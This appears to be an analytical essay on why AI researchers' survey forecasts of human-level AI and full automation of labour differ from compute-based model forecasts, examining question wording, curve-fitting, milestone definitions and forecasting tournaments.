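| 90% | 50 years | 100 years | 66 years | 132 years |

In both pairs of columns, the later date is many times as far away as the earlier one at the 10% level, but only about twice as far at the 90% level. We would expect this pattern if people pictured HLMI as one event and FAOL as the end of a list. But the survey columns would also fit a simpler explanation, that respondents add a flat delay of 35 to 50 years to HLMI, perhaps for building robots or for getting machines accepted.

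Changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys give some more direct evidence that people base their FAOL answers on the last occupation. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the average date for the last occupation, after Grace and colleagues trimmed the extreme answers, moved about 32 years earlier. The FAOL date moved about 38 years earlier. The surgeon's date moved by only six years and the truck driver's hardly at all. FAOL answers therefore shifted about as much as answers about the last occupation, as expected if people work out FAOL from it.

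In 2023, the jobs that respondents most often named as the slowest to be automated were in computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many of these AI researchers therefore named something close to their own profession as the last, or among the last, to be automated. They may be right, but this is also the kind of work whose difficulties they know best.

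None of this shows that the HLMI date is correct. "Every task" is a far longer list than "all occupations", and a respondent who pictures a single clever machine may forget the tasks that would take longest to automate. If so, the FAOL group's preparation would have improved its answers.

### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the form of its timing questions. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and usually 50 years (the fixed-years framing). Each respondent got the same form throughout, to avoid confusion.

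Respondents to both forms of the question give points on the same curve of probability over time, so their answers should agree. In 2023, the even chance of HLMI was 17 years away (2040) for people who gave years and 34 years away (2057) for people who gave probabilities. The published figure of 24 years comes from combining the two sets of answers.

The effect also appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. Among people who gave years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, while among people who gave probabilities, the median answer was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years.

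The two forms of the question give different dates for individual occupations as well as for HLMI. Adamczewski uses the example of retail salesperson. Asked for the chance that machines could do this job by 2043, the median respondent answered 50%. But among people asked for the year with a 50% chance, only about 15% named 2043 or later. Grace and colleagues also found in 2016 and 2022 that the fixed-years form always gave later dates. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace lists such inconsistency first among the survey's limitations, and explains that the organisers keep every version of a question because they know the wording affects the answers.

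Nobody has established the reason. One possibility is that respondents treat the years in the question as hints. If the question lists 10, 20 and 40 years, they may take that as the sensible range and place the event inside it or just beyond. Respondents who have to supply the years themselves are given no such range, and may think first of the next decade or two.

Misreading may add to the effect, because a respondent could take the three boxes in the fixed-years form as separate periods and split 100% between them. Suppose someone means a 20% chance in the first ten years, 30% in the second ten and 50% in the twenty after that. If they enter 20, 30 and 50, their forecast appears to reach 50% after 40 years, when they meant 20. Grace and colleagues found signs of this mistake. They removed 117 answers from 67 people whose probabilities added up to 100 and who had also given impossible, falling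 probabilities elsewhere. Anyone who made the mistake without ever giving falling probabilities would have stayed in the data, but judging by the number caught, such people are probably too few to double the forecast number of years.

The gap between HLMI, which concerns tasks, and FAOL, which concerns occupations, is also large with either form of the question. In the half of the sample that gave years, the median answers for an even chance were 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. In the half that gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

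The two milestones are also harder to compare because the last fixed-years question used 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL and everything else. The difference was a mistake in an early version of the survey, and AI Impacts has kept it so that the waves stay comparable.

### From three numbers to a curve

To get one date for the whole group, AI Impacts first fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. A gamma curve rises from 0% towards 100% and has two parameters, shape and scale. A curve with only two parameters usually can't pass exactly through three points, so the software picks the curve that minimizes the sum of squared errors in probability.

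The next step is to average the heights of all the curves in each year. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to the milestone within t years, then

> combined probability within t years = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n

The median date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Averaging the years themselves would not work because some people answered "never", which AI Impacts recorded in 2023 as 100 million years. This made the mean answer for an even chance of FAOL about 784,000 years, although the median was 70. If one averages probabilities instead, each "never" counts as 0% in every year, which still lowers the average. If a tenth of respondents answered "never", the other nine-tenths would have to average about 56% before the combined curve reached 50%.

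The combined date can be far from what a typical respondent believes. If two people have exponential curves, one with a median of 10 years and the other with a median of 100, the midpoint of their medians is 55 years, but their averaged curve reaches 50% after only about 26. At that point, the first person gives the milestone about an 83% chance of having been reached, and the second gives it about 17%. The second person's curve has more influence on later dates, and the averaged curve takes about 132 years to reach 80%, because the first person's curve has almost no probability left to add.

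Averaging therefore gives early dates for low probabilities and very late dates for high probabilities when people disagree strongly. The FAOL results are an extreme case. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the combined curve reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (six years earlier than the published 2116) and 80% only in 2843. Few respondents can have been thinking of a date that late. It results from a minority whose curves rise very slowly or not at all.

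He also found that, for 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gives FAOL a probability close to zero and another large group gives it one close to 100%. A median date in that range is roughly where the two groups balance, not a year that many people chose. This could be one reason the FAOL date has jumped by decades between waves, since a modest shift of people between the groups would move it a long way. The HLMI answers are less polarised.

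The curve matters most for people who never gave a date for an even chance at all. Take someone in the fixed-years group who says that FAOL has a 30% chance within 50 years. The survey has no later question, so the fitted curve has to supply the rest. With an exponential curve:

> 1 − 2^(−50/m) = 0.3, so m = 50 × ln 2 ÷ −ln 0.7 ≈ 97 years

The median m is almost twice as far away as the last year the survey asks about. A gamma curve with a slower start, the kind that describes two exponential waits in a row with equal means, would give a median of about 76 years for the same answer. The choice of curve moves the date by two decades even though the person's view hasn't changed.

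The actual FAOL answers need even more extrapolation. In the fixed-years group, the median response for the chance within 50 years was 10%. An exponential curve through that point reaches 50% after about 329 years, and the curve with the slower start does so after about 158. That second curve also fits the median answers for 10 and 20 years well, which were 0% and 2%. So for roughly half the FAOL sample, the date of an even chance often falls beyond the years the respondents were asked about. The other half estimated the time to an even chance directly, and their median answer was 70 years, or 2093.

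Adamczewski criticised the gamma fit on other grounds. A gamma curve can't always match all three of a respondent's points, and it is sometimes far off at one of them, always the lowest or the highest. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, and tried several alternatives. To his surprise, the combined forecast hardly changed, because most of the original fits had been acceptable and the bad ones had little effect on the average.

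That result rules out poor fitting as an important cause of the gap. The forecasts still depend on extrapolation, because even a curve that matches all three answers perfectly has to continue past the last one. The choice of average doesn't seem to be responsible either. Adamczewski took the median of the curves instead of their mean and got very similar median years for both questions, although the early and late ends of the forecasts moved. The arithmetic can push a distant date later and make it less stable, but the wording had already made the two groups' answers very different.

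### Merging the two questions

Adamczewski would combine the HLMI question, about tasks, with the FAOL question, about occupations, because he regards them as two ways of asking the same thing. AI Impacts already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree. If differing answers are a reason not to combine HLMI and FAOL, they are also a reason not to combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers.

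He pooled the two sets of answers with equal weight, even though more than twice as many people had answered about HLMI. With his flexible curves and the median instead of the mean, the merged forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

He also showed how far the respondents differ, where earlier charts had shown only a random selection of curves. The middle half of respondents gave full automation a chance of between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. Some of this spread is ordinary disagreement, and some comes from the different questions, since a person asked about occupations would presumably have given an earlier date if asked about tasks.

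He argues for merging partly because of how people use the survey. He looked at 20 academic articles that cite the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. The sample is small, but it clearly leans toward HLMI. Readers who know the survey from such citations will think that researchers expect full automation in the 2040s, and may never learn that an equally valid question produced a date in the 2110s.

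The drawback is that 2073 isn't an answer to any question AI Impacts asked. Averaging over the wording is a reasonable way to reduce its influence if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, but if respondents understood them as different events, the merged date describes neither. If one of the questions misled people, half of that error carries over into the merged date. Adamczewski reports only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement and very low confidence in using the median. He is much more confident that charts should show the range of opinion.

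### How much of the gap the wording can close

The Direct Approach, with its median of about 2036, and the 2023 survey are the best pair for testing this explanation. These are the dates that the same pool of researchers gave, depending on how AI Impacts asked and how one combines the answers:

| Forecast from the 2023 survey | Years ahead | Date | Years after the model's date |
|---|---|---|---|
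| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 17 | 2040 | 4 |
| Extrapolation from respondents' own estimates of progress | 19 | 2042 | 6 |
| HLMI, combined | 24 | 2047 | 11 |
| HLMI, fixed years | 34 | 2057 | 21 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged by Adamczewski | 50 | 2073 | 37 |
| FAOL, combined | 93 | 2116 | 80 |

Grace and colleagues think the 19-year extrapolation is an overestimate, because 60% of respondents said progress was faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said it was faster in the first half. Here, too, the researchers' answers are within a few years of the model's estimate.

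On these numbers, the choice of question and form could account for 76 of the 80 years between the model's date and the FAOL date, and for 7 of the 11 years between the model's date and the HLMI date. The remaining four years in each case are small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

This explanation fits later forecasts less well. The 2024 wave put HLMI 18 years ahead. If the fixed-probabilities answers were earlier than the combined ones by the same proportion as in 2023, they would have given about 13 years, or 2037. That falls within the 2030s, where *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* places the central estimates of compute-based models as of early 2026. But it is about ten years later than the AI Futures Project's 2027 date for SAR, and no wording in the published results gives a survey date that early.

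When two groups drawn from the same pool give different dates for the same event, at least one of the dates must be wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which. In favour of the HLMI answers, they are closer to the extrapolation from past progress and vary less between groups of respondents. In 2023, authors from the two original conferences and authors who had published only at the newly added venues differed by about three months on HLMI and by more than six years on FAOL. But consistent answers can still be inaccurate, and the FAOL group had the advantage of having spent a few minutes thinking about actual jobs.

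Adamczewski also mentions the possibility that expert opinion on this subject is "undefined or unstable". A researcher whose answer would move from 17 years to 93 with a change of wording probably doesn't have a date in mind for better questions to reveal. In that case it would be a mistake to treat 2040 as the researchers' true view because it is close to the models' dates, since someone who distrusted the models could equally choose 2116 because it is far from them.

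## Second explanation: the forecasts date different events

The AI Futures Project expects SAR in 2027, while the 2024 survey's forecast for HLMI is 2042. Both could be right, since a company might automate all its AI research in 2027 and engineers might then need another fifteen years to build machines that can also nurse patients and repair roofs more cheaply than people do. On this view, the two groups would mostly agree if asked about the same event.

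Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the forecasts of November 2026. He distinguishes between the time until someone develops an AI with particular abilities, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until people can no longer change the outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that differing definitions cause some, but not all, of the disagreement about dates. How much they could cause depends on how the milestones differ and how many years might separate them.

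### What each milestone requires

| Milestone | Physical work? | How much of the work | What has to happen | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAI | not specified | enough to match the impact of the Industrial Revolution | by definition, actual impact; in Cotra's model, an affordable training run | someone knows how to train the system |
| HLMI | yes | every task | machines are able to do it better and more cheaply than people | no major disruption to science |
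| FAOL | yes | every occupation | someone could build the machines | none |
| Automated coder | no | all coding at a leading AI company | the company would rather lose its human coders than its AI | no deliberate slowdown |
| SAR | no | all AI research at such a company | the company would rather have AI alone than the best researchers without AI | no deliberate slowdown |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | no | virtually all cognitive tasks | AI is at least as good as top human experts | no deliberate slowdown |

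An AI could reach the last three milestones without controlling a robot, but HLMI and FAOL include physical work such as plumbing and surgery. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, which would help explain why respondents expect FAOL so much later than HLMI.

But the researchers did not expect manual work to be automated last. In 2023 they thought AI would be able to wire a new house in 17 years and prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 22. The five categories they most often named as last to be automated included management and the arts, but no manual trade.

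Forecasters on Metaculus don't treat manual skill as a reason for a late date either. Metaculus's definition of general AI includes being able to assemble a model car, among other things, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that expected waits on Metaculus have fallen from about 50 years to about five, counting from 2025, even for questions with a robotics requirement.

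The milestones differ in whether AI must outperform people at most tasks or at every task. The automated coder's definition allows AI to be worse than people at parts of the job. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places this milestone at the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI that writes code very fast but is poor at talking to customers could meet that definition. SAR's definition also allows AI to be worse at parts of the job. HLMI, however, is delayed if people still do even one task better or more cheaply.

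TED-AI comes closer to HLMI but also leaves some work out. AI Futures Project defines TED-AI as a system that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do all of those jobs at once, since there may not be enough computation to run that many copies. HLMI also covers the other 5% of remote jobs and every job that people can't do remotely.

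AI might do most office work adequately long before it does all work better than people. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

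Success here means work of minimally sufficient quality, so even a 97% success rate would not amount to HLMI for those tasks. The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of tasks. An AI that succeeds at each task 95% of the time, independently, would complete twenty in a row without a failure only about 36% of the time.

The same results give a reason to doubt that the hardest tasks will take generations longer than typical ones. Mertens and colleagues found that AI mostly improves gradually and across many tasks together, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. If this also holds for harder work, the last tasks should not be very far behind the rest. However, they looked only at text, and the last tasks may not involve text.

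TAI requires a real effect on the world, but Cotra's model estimates when a developer could afford to train it. The developer would then still have to train the system and sell it, and other companies would have to change how they work. HLMI requires feasibility but not adoption, so it would come after the training becomes affordable and before the effect on the world. For narrower tasks, the survey told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year. A modeler and a survey respondent with identical views would therefore give different dates, and the modeler's would be earlier.

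It is less clear how long actual use would take. AI Futures Project describes a simple method that extrapolates AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. Revenue was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The team admits the method is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. Still, extrapolating the trend can give an early date even for a milestone that requires actual use, so the survey's later dates must come partly from respondents who don't expect such trends to last.

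**Conditions.** Someone who expects governments to halt AI development for ten years should add ten years to a FAOL date but not to a SAR date. Whether they should add them to an HLMI date depends on whether they count a halt as a "major negative disruption" to science, which the HLMI question leaves open.

Most of these differences make the models' milestones easier to reach, so we would expect the models to give earlier dates even if everyone agreed about how fast AI will progress.

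### A late date without manual work

A 2026 panel survey helps separate the effect of manual work from the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets two criteria for AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor. The system is compared with professionals as they performed in 2025, so it does not have to keep up with people who improve by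 using AI.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense will exist before 2100. Assuming it will, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% in about 2057. This figure is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it is fairer than 2050 to compare with a model's median, which usually includes the chance of a very late arrival.

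Both 2050 and 2057 are later than the survey's latest HLMI date of 2042, even though HLMI includes all the manual work that LEAP's definition leaves out. If manual work were the main reason for the late HLMI date, removing it should have produced an earlier date. The comparison isn't perfect, because different people answered and the definitions differ in other ways. LEAP's is stricter in requiring AI to beat strong professionals and be on sale, but more lenient in allowing it to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and to cost more than a person.

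The experts' dates may also differ from when they expect AGI to arrive, because LEAP asked when more than half of its own panelists would agree that AGI exists. If AI met both criteria in 2040 but panelists argued about it until 2045, the correct answer would be 2045. Panelists might also agree too early, after an impressive product launch. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader describes an error in how the institute presented answers to an earlier question of this kind, and thanks it for revising both the post and the underlying report.

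A footnote to the 2026 results adds another uncertainty by describing the milestone as AI outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but it doesn't require success in every occupation. Neither the wording nor a delay in reaching agreement seems likely to explain the whole difference from the AI Futures Project's forecast. In November its forecasters gave TED-AI, which is also limited to cognitive work, about an even chance of arriving before 2028.

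### The time between milestones

The models also estimate how quickly one milestone follows another. If those intervals are long enough, the dates from the models and the survey could be consistent with each other.

Tom Davidson's model has an interval of this kind between AI that can do 20% of the tasks in AI research and AI that can do all of them. The model measures the interval in effective compute, so its length in years depends on how fast effective compute grows. If the second stage needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, the interval lasts four years at tenfold annual growth and a little over eight at threefold growth, or less if AI speeds up the research along the way. This gives a sense of how long it might take to go from doing some of the work to doing all of it. The model's date is for the end of the interval, so it already includes the interval.

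The same arithmetic applies to the gaps between the Direct Approach and the 2023 survey. If effective compute triples each year, an 11-year lag between TAI and HLMI means that HLMI needs about 180,000 times as much as TAI, or a little over five factors of ten. That is large but imaginable. An 80-year lag between TAI and FAOL means about 38 factors of ten, while Cotra's lowest and highest anchors are only 28 apart. For the lag to be that long, either growth would have to slow drastically or something other than computation would have to hold back the last occupations.

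The AI Futures Project estimates the interval from the automated coder to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It defines ASI as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. Survey respondents answered a related question about how soon AI would be vastly better than humans once HLMI existed.

| Interval | Forecaster | Chance that it is short | Chance that it is no longer than |
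|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder to ASI | model with Lifland's settings, December 2025 | 26% within 1 year | 43% within 3 years |
| Automated coder to ASI | Lifland's own view, December 2025 | 30% within 1 year | 60% within 3 years |
| HLMI to AI vastly better than humans | median survey respondents, 2023 | 10% within 2 years | 60% within 30 years |

Lifland raised the model's figures mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and producing chips and in automating the wider economy. He also thought companies could shift towards research that needs less computation. On his figures, the median interval is a little over two years. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gives 2034 as the project's date for superintelligence at the time. That is about two to five years after the dates Lifland and Kokotajlo then gave for the automated coder.

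The model's runs vary because it is unclear whether AI research would keep getting faster once people no longer contribute to it. Better AI chooses better experiments, but good ideas also become harder to find. In the model's median case, if improving research taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of AI's effect on the speed of research would take about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would take less time than the last. Kokotajlo says he trusts the model less on this question than on the date of the automated coder.

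With Lifland's interval, a SAR in 2027 would lead to superintelligence by about 2030. HLMI in 2042 would then leave twelve years for machines to master manual work. It could take that long, because someone would still have to design robots, test them in homes and hospitals, and make them cheaper than human workers. A person who thought robots would be slow to develop even with superintelligent help could therefore expect both a SAR in 2027 and HLMI in 2042.

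If FAOL arrived in 2098, AI far better than any human engineer would have to remain unable to design a machine for some occupation for 68 years. Slow adoption could explain that gap only if respondents ignored the instructions. A disaster or a very long pause could explain it, but that would be a disagreement about the future rather than the definition.

The last row of the table also makes it hard to explain the HLMI gap by lags alone. The researchers gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence within a few years of AI being able to replace programmers, a much earlier milestone than HLMI. The two groups define the end point differently, but they clearly expect different speeds. Explaining the gap between the model's 2027 and the survey's 2042 by a slow transition means assuming a rate of progress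 closer to the researchers' view than the modelers'.

Other forecasters also doubted a rapid transition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the following few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. So they thought progress at three times the earlier pace was unlikely even if AI had some of the abilities of a SAR.

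The respondents answered before METR's November report, which put Anthropic at about twice the historical pace. That is slower than the threefold speed in the pilot study, though the top of METR's range just reaches it. The report makes short intervals more plausible, but one company's recent speed-up is not enough to establish how long AI would take to go from replacing researchers to replacing electricians.

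### Cotra's 2052 and the survey's 2060

The early forecasts pose a different problem for this explanation because their dates are too close together. Cotra's model put TAI only eight years before the 2022 survey's date for HLMI. Epoch AI, which lists both forecasts in one table, warns that their definitions differ. HLMI is a much stricter milestone, so the gap should have been longer if the two sides had agreed about AI. Eight years is not much time to go from an affordable training run to machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

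The probabilities for 2030 are harder still to reconcile. The researchers gave HLMI a 12% chance by then, while Cotra's model gave TAI 8%. Before machines can do every task more cheaply than people, someone must be able to afford to develop them. So anyone who gives HLMI a 12% chance by 2030 should give an affordable training run at least a 12% chance by then. On that reading, the difference in milestones made the researchers' greater optimism about the near future look smaller than it was.

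The near-agreement between Cotra's date and the researchers' could be a coincidence. The researchers may have read "every task" loosely, and if they pictured a single clever machine, they were dating something closer to TAI. Cotra's date was late partly because she expected algorithms to improve slowly.

The 2023 forecasts fit the explanation better. With its default inputs, Epoch AI's tool gave TAI a 70% chance by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The tool's median was 16 years earlier than Cotra's for a milestone of the same name. The survey's HLMI date moved earlier by nearly as much, so the gap between the model and survey dates grew only from 8 years to 11. We would expect a roughly constant gap if a fixed difference between TAI and HLMI caused it.

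Two pairs are not enough to establish a pattern, and Cotra's personal revision to 2040 doesn't fit it. But part of that twelve-year change came from lowering the bar for TAI, so the revision gives a rare upper limit on how much a change of definition moved a single forecaster's date. Twelve years is about the size of the gap between the Direct Approach and HLMI dates, and far less than the gap between the Direct Approach and FAOL dates.

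The definition of a forecast event can also change while its name stays the same. The AI Futures Project once required a SAR to match a company's best researchers working thirty times faster and in thirty times the numbers. A SAR now has to match only the researchers themselves. Anyone who compares an old SAR date with a new one without allowing for this change will overestimate how much the forecasters have changed their minds about AI.

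Some differences remain even when forecasts use the same milestone and model. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. They work together and had agreed on what they were forecasting, so the two-year gap came entirely from how each judged the inputs.

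## Third explanation: researchers have not weighed the compute arguments

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose a number for every input of their model before they gave a date. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey spent a median of 16 minutes on the whole questionnaire. When Grace and colleagues asked them in 2023 how much they had previously thought about when HLMI would arrive, only 7.6% answered "a great deal". Perhaps most of them have never followed the argument that uses compute to estimate a date, and would give earlier dates if someone explained it to them.

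### Building AI and forecasting it

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky argued against relying on AI researchers for these dates. He saw signs that they "aren't thinking too hard about the matter", and he doubted that their work qualifies them to forecast. He compared relying on them to asking solar power or oil companies to forecast climate change. They have useful knowledge, but in his view predicting where a technology will go is a different skill from developing it. The question also draws on neuroscience, economics and history, and he thought no job or credential makes anyone an expert on it.

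The people who run the survey mostly agree. Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill, or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. They also cite earlier research in which specialists forecast poorly in their own subjects. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*, Grace called the respondents "very unlikely to be experts in forecasting AI". She writes in AI Impacts' FAQ that where trustworthy quantitative models exist, they are better than guesses, but the two sides disagree about whether the compute models are trustworthy.

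Poor forecasting skill doesn't explain why the researchers' dates are later than the models'. Unskilled forecasters can be wrong in either direction, as Grace pointed out in the interview when discussing the survey's long-range answers. The third explanation also requires that people move towards earlier dates once they understand the compute argument.

When Karnofsky wrote, the survey and Cotra's model roughly agreed. His summary gave the date for a 50% chance as about 2060 according to the survey and about 2055 according to the model. He was giving a reason to discount the survey, and others needed to explain a difference between the two only later.

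### The jump after ChatGPT

The survey's history is the best evidence for this explanation. The HLMI date moved only one year between 2016 and 2022, although training runs grew enormously and Cotra published her model in 2020. It then moved 13 years in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. Cotra had already shortened her own forecast by about ten years in August 2022, three months before the launch. It looks as if the researchers paid little attention to the growth in compute until it led to a system they could try themselves.

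Grace said in the interview that the size of the change surprised her. She thought ChatGPT was the most obvious cause and suggested two ways it could have changed researchers' dates, neither of which involves working out how much computation anything requires. AI is a large field, so many researchers may not have known what others were doing. Or they may have changed their dates because everyone else seemed to be changing theirs.

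Forecasts for individual tasks hardly moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Across the 32 tasks in both, the average date became one year earlier, and the dates for 11 tasks became later. Respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move earlier. Even so, the expected wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. Someone with a worked-out view of how progress on tasks leads to HLMI would probably have revised the two forecasts more similarly.

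However, people who understand the compute arguments can also change their dates a lot after a piece of news. Lifland knows those arguments well, and he moved his SAR date from about 2030 to 2027 largely because of one report. A researcher in 2022 could have understood Cotra's model and still doubted that larger language models would ever be generally useful. ChatGPT would have given that person a good reason to change their date too.

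### What researchers said about computation

If respondents had never considered computation, we would expect them to underrate it. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought the fall in computing costs mattered most.

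The question's wording probably made that answer more likely. For computing costs, "half" meant half as far on a logarithmic scale, so a hundredfold fall in price would have been only a tenfold fall. That is a much larger cut than halving the number of researchers. Many people also answered 0% or 100%, which made Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question. The answers show that researchers know computation matters, but they could know that without ever having used it to project a date.

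The survey also described one of the arguments behind the newer models, which is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. After reading this argument, the median respondent in both 2022 and 2023 gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct.

People who know the argument well don't agree about it either. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that AI would go from being an assistant to developing AI on its own, but disagreed about what would happen after that, when the feedback loops in the timeline models have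 most of their effect.

A more direct test would compare the dates of respondents who had thought a lot about HLMI with those of everyone else. Grace and colleagues found that neither years in the field nor number of citations made a significant difference to HLMI dates. They don't publish the comparison by amount of thought, but anyone could make it from the public, anonymized answers. The result would be hard to interpret, because people who expect HLMI soon have more reason to think about it.

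### Four months of forecasting

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave participants much longer than 16 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who worked in teams and wrote down their reasoning. The organisers rewarded accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

Some of the tournament's questions covered inputs to compute models, including the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms. Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, a tool, the following spring. Hadshar, working with the institute, then entered the tournament's forecasts for spending and algorithms into the tool and left its other settings mostly unchanged.

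| | Epoch AI | Tournament experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 20% | 6% to 11% |
| Model's median date for TAI with these inputs | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Model's chance of TAI by 2070 with these inputs | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Chance of TAI by 2070 that the group itself gave | n/a | 16% | 3.75% |

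The groups expected slower growth than Epoch AI, which made the model's dates 16 and 29 years later. But this explains only a small part of their disagreement with the model about 2070. The experts' own answer was 60 percentage points below the model's default result, and using their inputs in the model accounts for 11 of those points, leaving 49. The superforecasters' answer was 72 points below the default, and their inputs account for 23, also leaving 49.

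A simple calculation shows how little they seem to have trusted this kind of model. Suppose that a forecaster thinks the model has a probability w of being right, and that TAI has no chance by 2070 if it is wrong. The forecaster's overall answer should then be

> stated chance = w × model's chance

This gives a w of about 25% for the experts (0.16 ÷ 0.65) and 7% for the superforecasters (0.0375 ÷ 0.53). These are upper limits, because anyone who thought TAI could also arrive in a way the model leaves out would have to trust the model less.

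Part of the difference comes from the tournament's milestone for transformative AI, which required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a single year. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organisers defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the world to a similar extent. That is more than three times their figure for transformative AI. It is still well below what the models give with the superforecasters' inputs: 22 points below the 35% from Cotra's model and 40 points below the Direct Approach's result.

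These forecasters must have known the inputs, because they had spent months estimating them. At least one team also knew of Cotra's work, since its notes describe the higher spending forecasts as following hers. The organisers concluded from the forecasters' comments that they would probably not have accepted her model's assumptions. A forecaster could agree with her about every trend and still doubt those assumptions, for example by thinking that a company could afford the computation long before anyone knew how to train transformative AI.

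The tournament forecasters may not have known what their own numbers implied under the Direct Approach, because it didn't exist yet. Some might have given a higher chance of TAI if they had seen that their inputs led to 65% or 53%. Still, it seems more likely that most of the difference came from forecasters rejecting the model's structure, because people who had discussed the subject for months were unlikely to miss a gap of 49 points.

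The tournament's experts also did not represent AI researchers well. Too few AI specialists answered the relevant questions to analyse separately, so the expert results include people who study nuclear weapons, biosecurity and climate change. The experts' answers were also inconsistent, because they gave the same economic growth a 16% chance by 2070 but only a 10% chance by 2100. The 16% is therefore a rough figure, though no plausible correction would bring it near 65%. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the main questions about inputs to Cotra's model.

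In the same summer, the AI Impacts respondents gave HLMI a 40% chance by 2050. Cotra's model gave TAI a little under 50% by then, so the respondents were much closer to it than the superforecasters were, despite having spent far less time on the question. If thinking about the arguments reliably led to earlier dates, we would expect the superforecasters to have given the earlier dates. But superforecasters differ from AI researchers in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

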